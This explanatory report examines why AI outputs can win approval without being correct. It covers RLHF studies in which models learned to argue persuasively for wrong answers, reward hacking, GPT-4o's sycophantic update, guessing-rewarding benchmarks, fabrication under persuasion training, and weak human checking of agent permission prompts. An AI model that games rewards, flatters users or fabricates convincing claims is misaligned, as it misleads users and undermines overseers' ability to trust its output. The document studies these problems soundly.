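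People may not rate a model more highly when it really is less partial. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one version of a model to put accuracy before agreement and gave another no special instructions. On a standard set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the instructed version was right 82 percent of the time when the user pushed back, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary one. People who used both versions for everyday tasks rated the instructed one less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. Their finished writing was about equally good with either version, so they may not have seen the benefit of the instructed version's accuracy.

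### How to tell a virtue from its performance

Developers have good reasons to want all of these features. Working through intermediate steps improves models' answers, as Palod and colleagues accept, and Naveed and Fain's results suggest that telling a model to be objective can make it more accurate under pressure. Sounding doubtful can sometimes help a model to be more careful. Stanford University reports that a model became more critical of the user when researchers told it to begin its reply with "wait a minute".

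Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution for Claude in training. Under it, the model should convey no more and no less confidence than it has, show reasoning that reflects what actually drives its behaviour, and be balanced on political questions without false balance where the evidence is clear. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes an objective point of view the default. Its 2025 version also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. By that standard, hedging everything is a poor strategy, because hedging improves wrong answers but makes right ones worse.

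These documents describe the companies' aims. Researchers can test whether a feature in a finished product meets those aims by measuring whether it predicts correctness and whether it leads people to check the answers that need checking.

Researchers can test whether a feature predicts errors as they would for polish or length, by comparing one model's error rates with and without it. In the example of the 100 summaries, the well-placed hedges do predict errors, which appear in 40 percent of the hedged summaries and 2.5 percent of the rest. A feature that appears in every answer can't predict which ones are wrong. If a model always shows its reasoning and always sounds neutral, the analyst has to look for something that varies, such as a contradiction in the reasoning.

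To test whether a feature such as a hedge or visible reasoning helps reviewers choose what to check, researchers would give two groups the same answers, show the feature to only one group, and allow each reviewer enough time to check a fifth of the answers. If the feature works, the group that sees it should find more errors. An accurate hedge could fail this test if reviewers ignore it, and visible reasoning could fail if they spend their time reading the trace instead of opening the source. Researchers should also count the errors left in the unchecked answers and ask reviewers how sure they are of those answers. If reviewers who saw the feature are surer but left just as many errors, the feature has reassured them without helping them check.

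## How to tell whether training rewards seeming competent

Preference training can make each new version of a model seem better than the last without reducing its mistakes, because raters may reward the same features that reassure users. Developers can check for this by measuring how often the model is right, and how often people think it is, before and after training.

### Correctness, approval and score

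*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities. *Correctness* is whether an output is right according to an answer key, a full set of tests, or experts with as much time as they need. Developers want correctness, but measuring it on every output usually costs too much. *Human approval* is whether a person with limited time judges the output to be right. The *score* is the reward model's rating of the output.

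Preference training raises the score and usually approval with it, but correctness may not follow.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score from the reward model usually means a better answer. Later, the model produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, and features such as an authoritative tone can determine the score. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score goes up while the model gets worse at the real task.

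Suppose a share *c* of a model's outputs are correct, and reviewers approve a share *h* of the correct ones and a share *f* of the wrong ones (so *f* is one minus the catch rate). Overall approval is

$$A = c\,h + (1-c)\,f$$

Developers need to measure approval separately for right and wrong answers, because overall approval can rise even when no answer has improved. Suppose half the answers are right, and reviewers approve 70 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 55 percent. If training makes reviewers approve 65 percent of the wrong answers and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 67.5 percent. An increase in approval of right answers would be a real gain, because it would mean that people recognise right answers more often.

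| Measured before and after training | If the work improves | If only the appearance improves |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, judged without a time limit | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| Approval by reviewers with little time | Rises roughly in step with correctness | Rises without correctness |
| Approval of wrong outputs, on questions both versions get wrong | Changes little | Rises |
| Escaped errors per 100 outputs | Fall | Stay the same or rise |

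The reward model's score rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. It also helps if developers train a second copy of the model on correctness itself. If wrong answers become much more convincing only in the copy trained on the score, training on the score is probably the cause.

The analyst can't make most of these comparisons, because she sees neither the score nor the model before training. She could repeat her old audits on two releases of her chatbot, but the releases would differ in many other ways.

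### The first direct test

Wen and colleagues made these comparisons on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, another model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. Both models were small even then, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

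For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own requests. For code, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot study had mostly tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated more strongly with reviewers' later judgements (0.59) than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

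The 35 people who reviewed the reading answers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. All of them earned more for correct judgements, and none knew which version of the model they were reviewing.

| | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
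|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Code | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, reviewers misjudged 58.5 percent of the answers after training, which is worse than random guessing.

The reviewers were still trying, since those doing the reading task used their full three minutes with both versions, and the code reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for at least 71 percent of reviewers in every setting, so a few gullible reviewers do not explain the result.

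Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, made-up statistics convinced a reviewer that a wrong answer about academic publishing was right. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its mistake was easier to find because the code was better organised.

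Wen and colleagues also trained copies of the models on correctness itself. Those copies got more answers right, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less.

### Bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). When they reran the reading task, their models learned to choose the same answer, "A" or "B", for nearly every question. They then looked for the reason in the original code.

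The code had cut every story down to a short opening passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the questions could still be answered from these passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent could not. The reward models never saw the story. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing. In the coding task, the code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that reviewers struggled with.

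The researchers then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the score rose, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50 percent.

When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing text problem but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little. Despite what Chandna and colleagues say in their summary, it doesn't fully explain the reward hacking, because the newer model or the added reasoning may also have mattered. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, since it requires accuracy to fall. It excludes a model whose score rises while its accuracy stays at chance, which is close to what Wen and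 colleagues had reported.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that limiting the information was deliberate, meant to reflect realistic human evaluation, and that judges in earlier research hadn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this and that the earlier judges had other ways to check an argument.

The defence is partly fair, because a rater comparing two summaries of a sixty-page audit probably won't read the audit. But a developer who found that the model itself couldn't see most of the audit would treat that as a fault and fix it.

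The human results still hold for these models. Reviewers, who had the story, accepted many more wrong answers after training. But the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary preference training has this effect, or that 24 points is typical. It better supports the narrower claim that a model can learn to argue well for wrong answers when neither it nor the reward model has the information needed to find the right one. The coding result is less clear, because the cuts there were milder and Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain that model. They also didn't repeat any of the human reviews.

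They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how often it happens when the feedback comes from paid raters.

### A lower catch rate without deceit

Training can make errors harder to catch even if the model never learns to argue for anything false. Raters penalise only the errors they notice, so training tends to remove the obvious ones first.

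Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, 60 of them obvious and 40 subtle. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 20 percent of the subtle ones. Training then removes 50 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 60 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 35 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 62 | 16 |
| Catch rate | 62% | 36% |
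| Escaped errors | 38 | 29 |

The catch rate falls sharply, but the model has improved and reviewers miss fewer errors. Someone who saw only the catch rate might conclude that the model had learned to mislead its reviewers.

The improvement could still leave users worse off. Reviewers now find about a quarter as many errors as before, while the true number has fallen by only about half. If reviewers stop checking because they find fewer errors, they will miss all 45 that remain, more than the 38 they missed before training.

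Some of the coding results fit this pattern. Wen and colleagues noticed that reviewers often looked first for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of those. The researchers compared acceptance only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the difference in acceptance can't be simply due to the trained model solving the easy problems. But its wrong programs may have contained subtler mistakes. Correctness hardly changed in their experiment, so reviewers missed more errors, unlike in the example.

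### Length, formatting and style

Raters can also reward features that have nothing to do with errors. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, cite research finding that raters preferred longer answers, that models' answers grew longer as a result, and that length accounted for much of the apparent gain from preference training. They also cite research finding that raters and reward models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites work from 2024 for the claim that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

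Even a small preference can matter. Suppose a reward model gives half a point for every 100 extra words. By the formula that links scores to raters' choices, adding 200 words to one of two otherwise equal answers raises its chance of being preferred from 50 to 73 percent. It is far easier to train a model to add 200 words to almost any answer than to train it to be right.

Zamaraeva and colleagues tested the phrase "rather than", which research papers now use about seven times as often as in 2019. They used four open reward models to score 424 sentences containing the phrase, with and without the "rather than" clause. All four models scored the longer version higher on average. When the researchers replaced the clause with one of the same length that made no contrast, the replacement still produced between 54 and 70 percent of the increase. The higher scores therefore came mostly from the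 additional text. The rest of the increase could come from the contrast or from the content of the original clause.

People showed a similar preference. In two datasets of human ratings, the odds that a rater chose an answer were 24 and 37 percent higher if it contained the phrase, after controlling for the answer's length.

But a preference among raters doesn't prove that training passes it on to the model. Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, from before and after preference training, and found that the phrase was no more common afterwards. They had few examples to count, so they could have missed a small increase. Recent commercial models use the phrase heavily, but outsiders can't make the same comparison without access to the versions from before preference training.

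### Agreement and the GPT-4o update

Raters also favour answers that agree with them, according to research that Zamaraeva and colleagues cite. A rater with a mistaken belief may mark down an answer that corrects it, unless she checks. Preference training can then produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a chatbot more after it took their side, so user ratings could easily push a model towards sycophancy.

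OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

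The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so it had good evidence that users liked the update and little about whether the update was sycophantic.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem came from the ratings. But the case supports the distinction Chandna and colleagues draw between users and paid raters. A paid rater can follow instructions to look things up, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up may be judging advice about her own quarrel.

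### Tests that reward guessing

A grader can reward bluffing even if it doesn't prefer confident prose. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

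Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of guessing a date correctly. A guess earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, and the model should abstain. With a chance *p* of being right and a penalty *L* for being wrong, guessing pays only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

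A penalty of 3 points therefore makes guessing worthwhile only above 75 percent. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, although its formula gives 3.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, tested what caution costs under ordinary scoring. They gave four leading models of late 2025 a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Their published scores imply these approximate results:

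| | Right answers, normal | Right answers, with abstention | Wrong answers, normal | Wrong answers, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Every model scored lower when it abstained on a test that counts only right answers, although it also gave far fewer wrong answers. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the more cautious one.

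Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all of them scored below zero without the double check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

This is good evidence that ordinary scoring favours bluffing, but the researchers didn't train models under different scoring rules, so it can't show how much bluffing the scoring causes. They also trace some made-up answers to the first stage of training, before raters have any influence. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model trained on it to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

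### Training a model to persuade

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested a more extreme reward, based almost entirely on how much an audience changed its mind. Two small models played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to spot. A larger model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three speeches.

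When a sceptical juror started at a 10 percent probability of guilt, the smaller prosecutor model raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when they tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on. Logical arguments tended to persuade the juror too, and the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication.

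Training also made the models worse at recognising their own fabrications when the researchers asked them whether a claim was true. Some fabrications may therefore have been errors the models couldn't detect rather than deliberate deception.

Wei and colleagues tried listing the forbidden tactics in the instructions and training the models on clean examples beforehand. Each reduced the use of those tactics at first, but the effect weakened as training for persuasion continued. They also taught the models to detect fabrications, which the models learned to do almost perfectly while still using about as many forbidden tactics as before.

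Penalising forbidden tactics worked better, cutting the smaller model's use of these tactics by 57 percent, but its persuasiveness grew by only 27 percent. Combining the penalty with clean examples from a stronger model cut the use of forbidden tactics by 72 percent and raised persuasiveness by 31 percent.

The real reductions may be smaller than reported, because the researchers used one model to identify the tactics, and its labels determined both the penalty and the results. The prosecutors could have learned to use tactics that this model missed, just as a chatbot can learn to make errors that raters miss. The juror was also a model, so the experiment doesn't show that the inventions would convince people.

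### When training rewards being right

Developers can avoid much of this problem where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, because a persuasive explanation earns no reward if the answer is wrong. The copies that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness became more accurate, with a much smaller rise in wrong answers that people accepted.

The benefit depends on the quality of the check. The reward in the main coding experiment was also automatic, but it used only the two easiest tests, and training against it made wrong programs harder to catch. Training against the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, made the programs more accurate.

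Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't test how the model reached it. Wang and colleagues point out that a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn the same reward. A simple right-or-wrong reward also gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can still earn more reward by guessing.

Many of the tasks people give chatbots have no such check. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether the user asked for the right feature. It can compare a quotation with its source, but it can't easily determine whether the quotation was fairly chosen, whether medical advice suits a particular patient or whether a business plan is wise. Developers can use an AI judge for these tasks, but Wang and colleagues warn that the model being trained then inherits the judge's blind spots.

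A program could check part of the analyst's summary by confirming that every figure in it appears in the audit. But to learn whether the summary left out a finding that her manager needed, the developer would have to pay someone who knows the subject to read all sixty pages.

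## How product design removes or dulls the moment of checking

Even a carefully trained model makes mistakes, and the design of the product built on it affects whether anyone notices them. One chatbot might link a figure to its source, while another built on the same model leaves the user to search a sixty-page file for it. People outside the company can inspect these design choices, though they usually can't inspect how the model was trained.

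### How to review a product

A reviewer can take a typical task and list every point at which a user could notice an error before acting on the output. For each point, she writes down what the product shows the user, how much time and effort a check would take, and what happens if the user does nothing (the *default*).

After the analyst uploads her audit, she could notice an error while reading the summary or by looking up the source page for a figure. Looking up a figure takes perhaps ten seconds if a link opens the right page, and several minutes if she has to search the file. The screen shows her a finished text that she can paste into her briefing without checking anything.

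This kind of review shows where a product makes checking difficult. The reviewer needs records of what users do, or planted errors, to find out how many people check anyway.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are a good place to begin because they often stop and wait for a decision, which leaves a record. An agent that requests permission before each command gives its user about four chances to notice an error:

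| Point | What the design shows | What a check costs | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended work, in ordinary language | A few minutes' reading | The agent waits |
| Permission prompt | One command | Seconds, if she knows what the command does | The agent waits, but one keypress approves |
| Work in progress | A stream of actions | Continuous attention | The agent carries on |
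| Finished change | The altered code and any test results | Minutes to hours | The change waits, unless it goes live automatically |

Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 show that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans. Anthropic thinks many people approve prompts by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show this. Most commands are harmless, so a user who checked every prompt would still approve nearly all of them.

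The gap between the two figures doesn't measure attention either. A plan is more likely than a single command to differ from what the user wanted, and she may reject it just to ask for changes. But a plan still seems to be a better place to check, because it usually comes before the work starts and she can compare it with her intentions without knowing what each command does.

Anthropic also ran a planted-error test, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

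Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This pattern is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading approval requests because nearly all the earlier ones were harmless.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts would therefore not be enough to make people reliable reviewers. Some testers may not have recognised the danger. Part of the decline may also come from differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts had been approving quickly from the start.

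Anthropic had an interest in showing that human review works badly, because it published the study to justify a new default in which automated review replaces most prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and an engineer whose own database was at risk would probably be more careful. But even if she caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, she would still approve more than half of them.

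Many users had already removed the prompts themselves, and users do this more often as they gain experience. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62 percent had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this kind. Clicking "don't ask again" approves commands the user hasn't seen, and the product offers that choice just when a prompt has interrupted her.

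### Search summaries

Search summaries appear without an approval prompt. Google decides when to show an AI Overview, its AI-written summary above the search results, and readers see it without asking for it. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7 percent of all searches and 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The film experiments showed that people often adopt advice they didn't request.

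Readers who checked would sometimes find a problem. Xu and colleagues split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the summary cited. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1 percent of the claims. Another 7 percent had no support in the text the researchers retrieved, although some of these claims may have been supported by text they failed to collect. A source's credibility had little to do with how well it supported the claims, so a reader who recognises a respected website among the links still doesn't know whether the summary reports it correctly.

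Checking Google's AI summary can take more steps on a phone than on a computer. On a computer, the summary displays up to three sources beside the text. On a phone, it may display none until the reader taps "Show more", according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). To check the answer she already has, she then has to open a source and find the relevant passage.

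In Pew Research Center's browsing data, people clicked on ordinary search results less often when an AI summary appeared. Chapekis and colleagues found that this difference remained after accounting for the length and wording of the search and each person's habits, but they couldn't show that the summaries caused it.

Agarwal and Sen provide stronger evidence from an experiment in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. More than 1,000 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks, and some of them saw Google's results without AI summaries. When summaries appeared, they cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent. People who still clicked spent about as long on the websites as people who saw no summaries, so there is no sign that they made up for the lost visits by reading more carefully.

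Many of the lost clicks would not have been checks, but someone who opens two websites may notice that they disagree. The list of results is still there below an AI Overview, but patients can now get an answer and stop without choosing a source. *Invisible prescribers* (2025), a BMJ commentary on health searches, goes too far in arguing that AI Overviews remove patients' chance to cross-check advice across varied results.

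### Where a chat assistant puts its sources

Chat assistants can list their sources in full, hide them behind a button, or show them when the user hovers over a citation. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) compared designs like these in a study of 394 people, who used a chatbot with web search to write a short essay on a controversial topic.

When the sources were always visible, below the answer or beside it, participants moved the mouse over them about 24 to 27 times each. When they had to open a list or point at a citation to see the details, they did so about 4 to 5 times. The higher count probably overstates how much people read, because a mouse crossing the screen will pass over a visible panel by accident.

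Clicks are harder to make by accident, and they were rare. Participants clicked most, an average of 0.85 times each, when they had to open a list to see the sources, and least, 0.32 times, when pointing at a citation showed a preview. He and Liu suggest that the preview made people feel less need to open the page. It contained only a title, the website's name and a short extract, so people could use it to spot an irrelevant source but seldom to tell that the answer had misreported one. Participants were told to use accurate and credible information, so ordinary users may click even less.

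Some people still check sources that are folded away. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), another comparison of source displays, found that people who opened a folded panel tended to read it more deeply than people who had other designs. The panel may not have caused this, since people who open it are probably more determined to check. The display had no significant effect on how much people trusted the assistant, so a company that tested the designs with a trust survey could conclude that the placement of sources doesn't matter.

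### Standing disclaimers

Chat products often carry a permanent line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested that wording with 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3 percent of the time without the warning and 15.9 percent with it.

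The title claims more than the result supports. The students followed the advice so rarely that a warning had little room to reduce the rate further, and the margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled it. Both diagnoses were also plausible in every case, so a student who changed her mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The trial shows that the warning had no large effect on people who were already sceptical, but not how a warning would affect people who aren't.

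Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a disclaimer that did help on one task. They gave 400 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, followed by advice from a model that was right half the time. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know their full situation. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice:

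| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% |
| Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong | 44% | 56% |

Together, these changes significantly improved how well people chose when to follow the advice, although their final scores didn't clearly improve. The same disclaimer had no reliable overall benefit when people estimated the number of objects in a picture. Participants saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it with repetition. Participants also couldn't act on it, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. The disclaimer may have made them more cautious, but the experiment can't show whether it would lead anyone to check a source.

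*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people handle mistaken AI output. It concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, while sources and other features that make checking easier work better. A permanent warning, like a hedge on all 100 of the analyst's summaries, doesn't help readers decide which outputs to check.

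Some warnings are also easy to miss. Google has said its summaries tell people when to seek expert advice or verify the information. But according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a reader who looked up a medical question saw no disclaimer with the first part of the summary. She had to click "Show more" and scroll past the additional advice to find one in smaller, lighter type. People who are satisfied with the first few lines most need the warning, but they would never see it.

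Chatbots seldom put a warning in the answer itself. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports research in which only about 1 percent of models' answers to health questions in 2025 included one. The researchers counted only statements that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count.

### One-click acceptance

Code editors increasingly suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. She accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab and rejects it by continuing to type, so the default is safer than a search summary's. But accepting takes one keypress, while checking means reading the code and perhaps running it.

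Cursor, which makes one of these editors, trains its model on which suggestions users accept and reject. It says the system handles more than 400 million requests a day and that it tries to keep the acceptance rate high. Acceptance measures perceived competence, because programmers usually press Tab before running the code.

Acceptance rates can rise without people becoming more careless. Cursor announced that a new version of its model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the 28 percent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected. This saves programmers time but doesn't show that the accepted code is any better.

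GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate for its assistant, Copilot, and 20 percent more characters that programmers accepted and then kept. The second measure is closer to correctness because it excludes a line that a programmer accepts and deletes ten minutes later, but it still includes errors that nobody finds.

### Why companies remove friction

Companies are fairly open about their reasons for making products quicker to use. Anthropic says that customers using its automated review produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to review and merge. Early adopters may have been more productive anyway, but an engineering manager comparing two tools will notice the extra output sooner than a missed error.

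Alphabet, Google's parent company, tells investors how often people return to Search. In its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), it credited AI Overviews with "meaningful query growth". In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that people love the company's AI search features and are "coming back to Search more". He also reported a 19 percent rise in revenue from search and other advertising.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, however, people who saw the summaries didn't search more and were no more satisfied than people who didn't see them. Two weeks may be too short for habits to change, and the experiment would have missed new kinds of search that Alphabet can observe. Agarwal (2026) reports that the summaries didn't affect clicks on advertisements, so the company has less reason to worry about the lost clicks on ordinary results.

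Safeguards that work can lower satisfaction scores. Bo and colleagues tested the disclaimer and two other measures against overreliance, and participants rated the advice as less helpful when any of the three was used. A product team that kept whichever version users found most helpful would have dropped the disclaimer, even though it improved people's choices on the logic questions. Marketing can also weaken a disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company posting it often advertises the same system as reliable.

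This evidence doesn't prove that a company hid its sources to stop people from checking. Shi and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of a manipulative pattern for this reason. One of their categories covers chatbot replies that obscure where information came from and so prevent verification. A reviewer can likewise assess a product's layout by its effect on checking, without knowing what the designers wanted.

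A company may still be legally responsible when a customer doesn't check what its chatbot says. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information its chatbot had given a customer, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### If nobody reads the prompts

Companies accused of removing safeguards can reasonably reply that prompts don't protect people who don't read them. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to approve. Users who catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands would spend about ten hours approving prompts to stop one. Prompts can also make things worse. Anthropic reports that engineers at Gusto, a customer, were so tired of them that some were starting to skip permission checks entirely.

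The reply is convincing for routine permission prompts, provided that whatever replaces them catches at least as much, but it doesn't justify removing every prompt. A single request before an agent deletes a database takes up almost none of a programmer's time over a year, and she may read it more carefully if she sees few others. The planted-command study didn't test this, because its dangerous command appeared among routine ones.

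The reply is much weaker for sources. Few people open them, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, those who did were more likely to answer correctly when the model was wrong. Hiding the links would deny them that chance and save everyone else very little time. A standing disclaimer is more like the permission prompt, in that removing it might do little harm, but keeping it can make a company think it has dealt with the problem.

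### What remains to check when approval is automatic

An automated reviewer that blocks dangerous commands does not necessarily check whether the program does what its user needs. An agent may run only safe commands and still write code that calculates a tax wrongly. The user therefore still has to check the plan beforehand and the result afterward. Anthropic also recommends that people keep reviewing Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

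With automatic approval, the user does most of her checking in one go, on work she may not have watched. Some of Anthropic's customers let agents run overnight, then review the finished changes in the morning. If a team produces 25 percent more changes and spends the same total time reviewing them, each change gets 20 percent less review time on average. Passing tests are also weaker evidence if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, since both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

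On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which brings it to many people who don't write software. An analyst who has an agent read an audit, write a briefing and save it to a shared folder has no tests to run on the briefing. Automated review may stop the agent from sending the file to the wrong place, but she still has to open the audit to check that the briefing is accurate.

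## How to estimate the errors that get through and choose what to check

The analyst can't open every audit behind every briefing, so she needs a rough idea of how many errors reach her manager and which ones an hour of checking would most likely catch.

### The formula for escaped errors

An *escaped error* is a wrong output that somebody uses because nobody caught it. The number of escaped errors depends on the model's error rate *p*, the share *c* of its outputs that people check, and their catch rate *d* on those outputs. People stop an error only if they check that output and the check works, so they stop a share *cd* of the errors and the rest escape:

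$$\text{escaped errors} = p\,(1 - cd)$$

Suppose the analyst's department uses 1,000 summaries a year and 10 percent contain an error. Staff check 80 percent of the summaries and catch 70 percent of the errors in those, so 44 of the 100 errors get through. Then the developer releases a model that makes half as many errors. Staff relax and check only 20 percent of the summaries. They skim those and catch half of the errors in them, so 45 of the 50 errors get through.

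| | Error rate | Share checked | Catch rate | Errors caught per 1,000 | Errors escaped per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 80% | 70% | 56 | 44 |
| Better model, checking collapses | 5% | 20% | 50% | 5 | 45 |
| Better model, some checking survives | 5% | 50% | 60% | 15 | 35 |
| Much better model, nobody checks | 2% | 0% | n/a | 0 | 20 |

When checking falls far enough, halving the error rate doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. The department would probably believe that fewer were getting through, because staff used to find an error about once a week and now find one every ten weeks.

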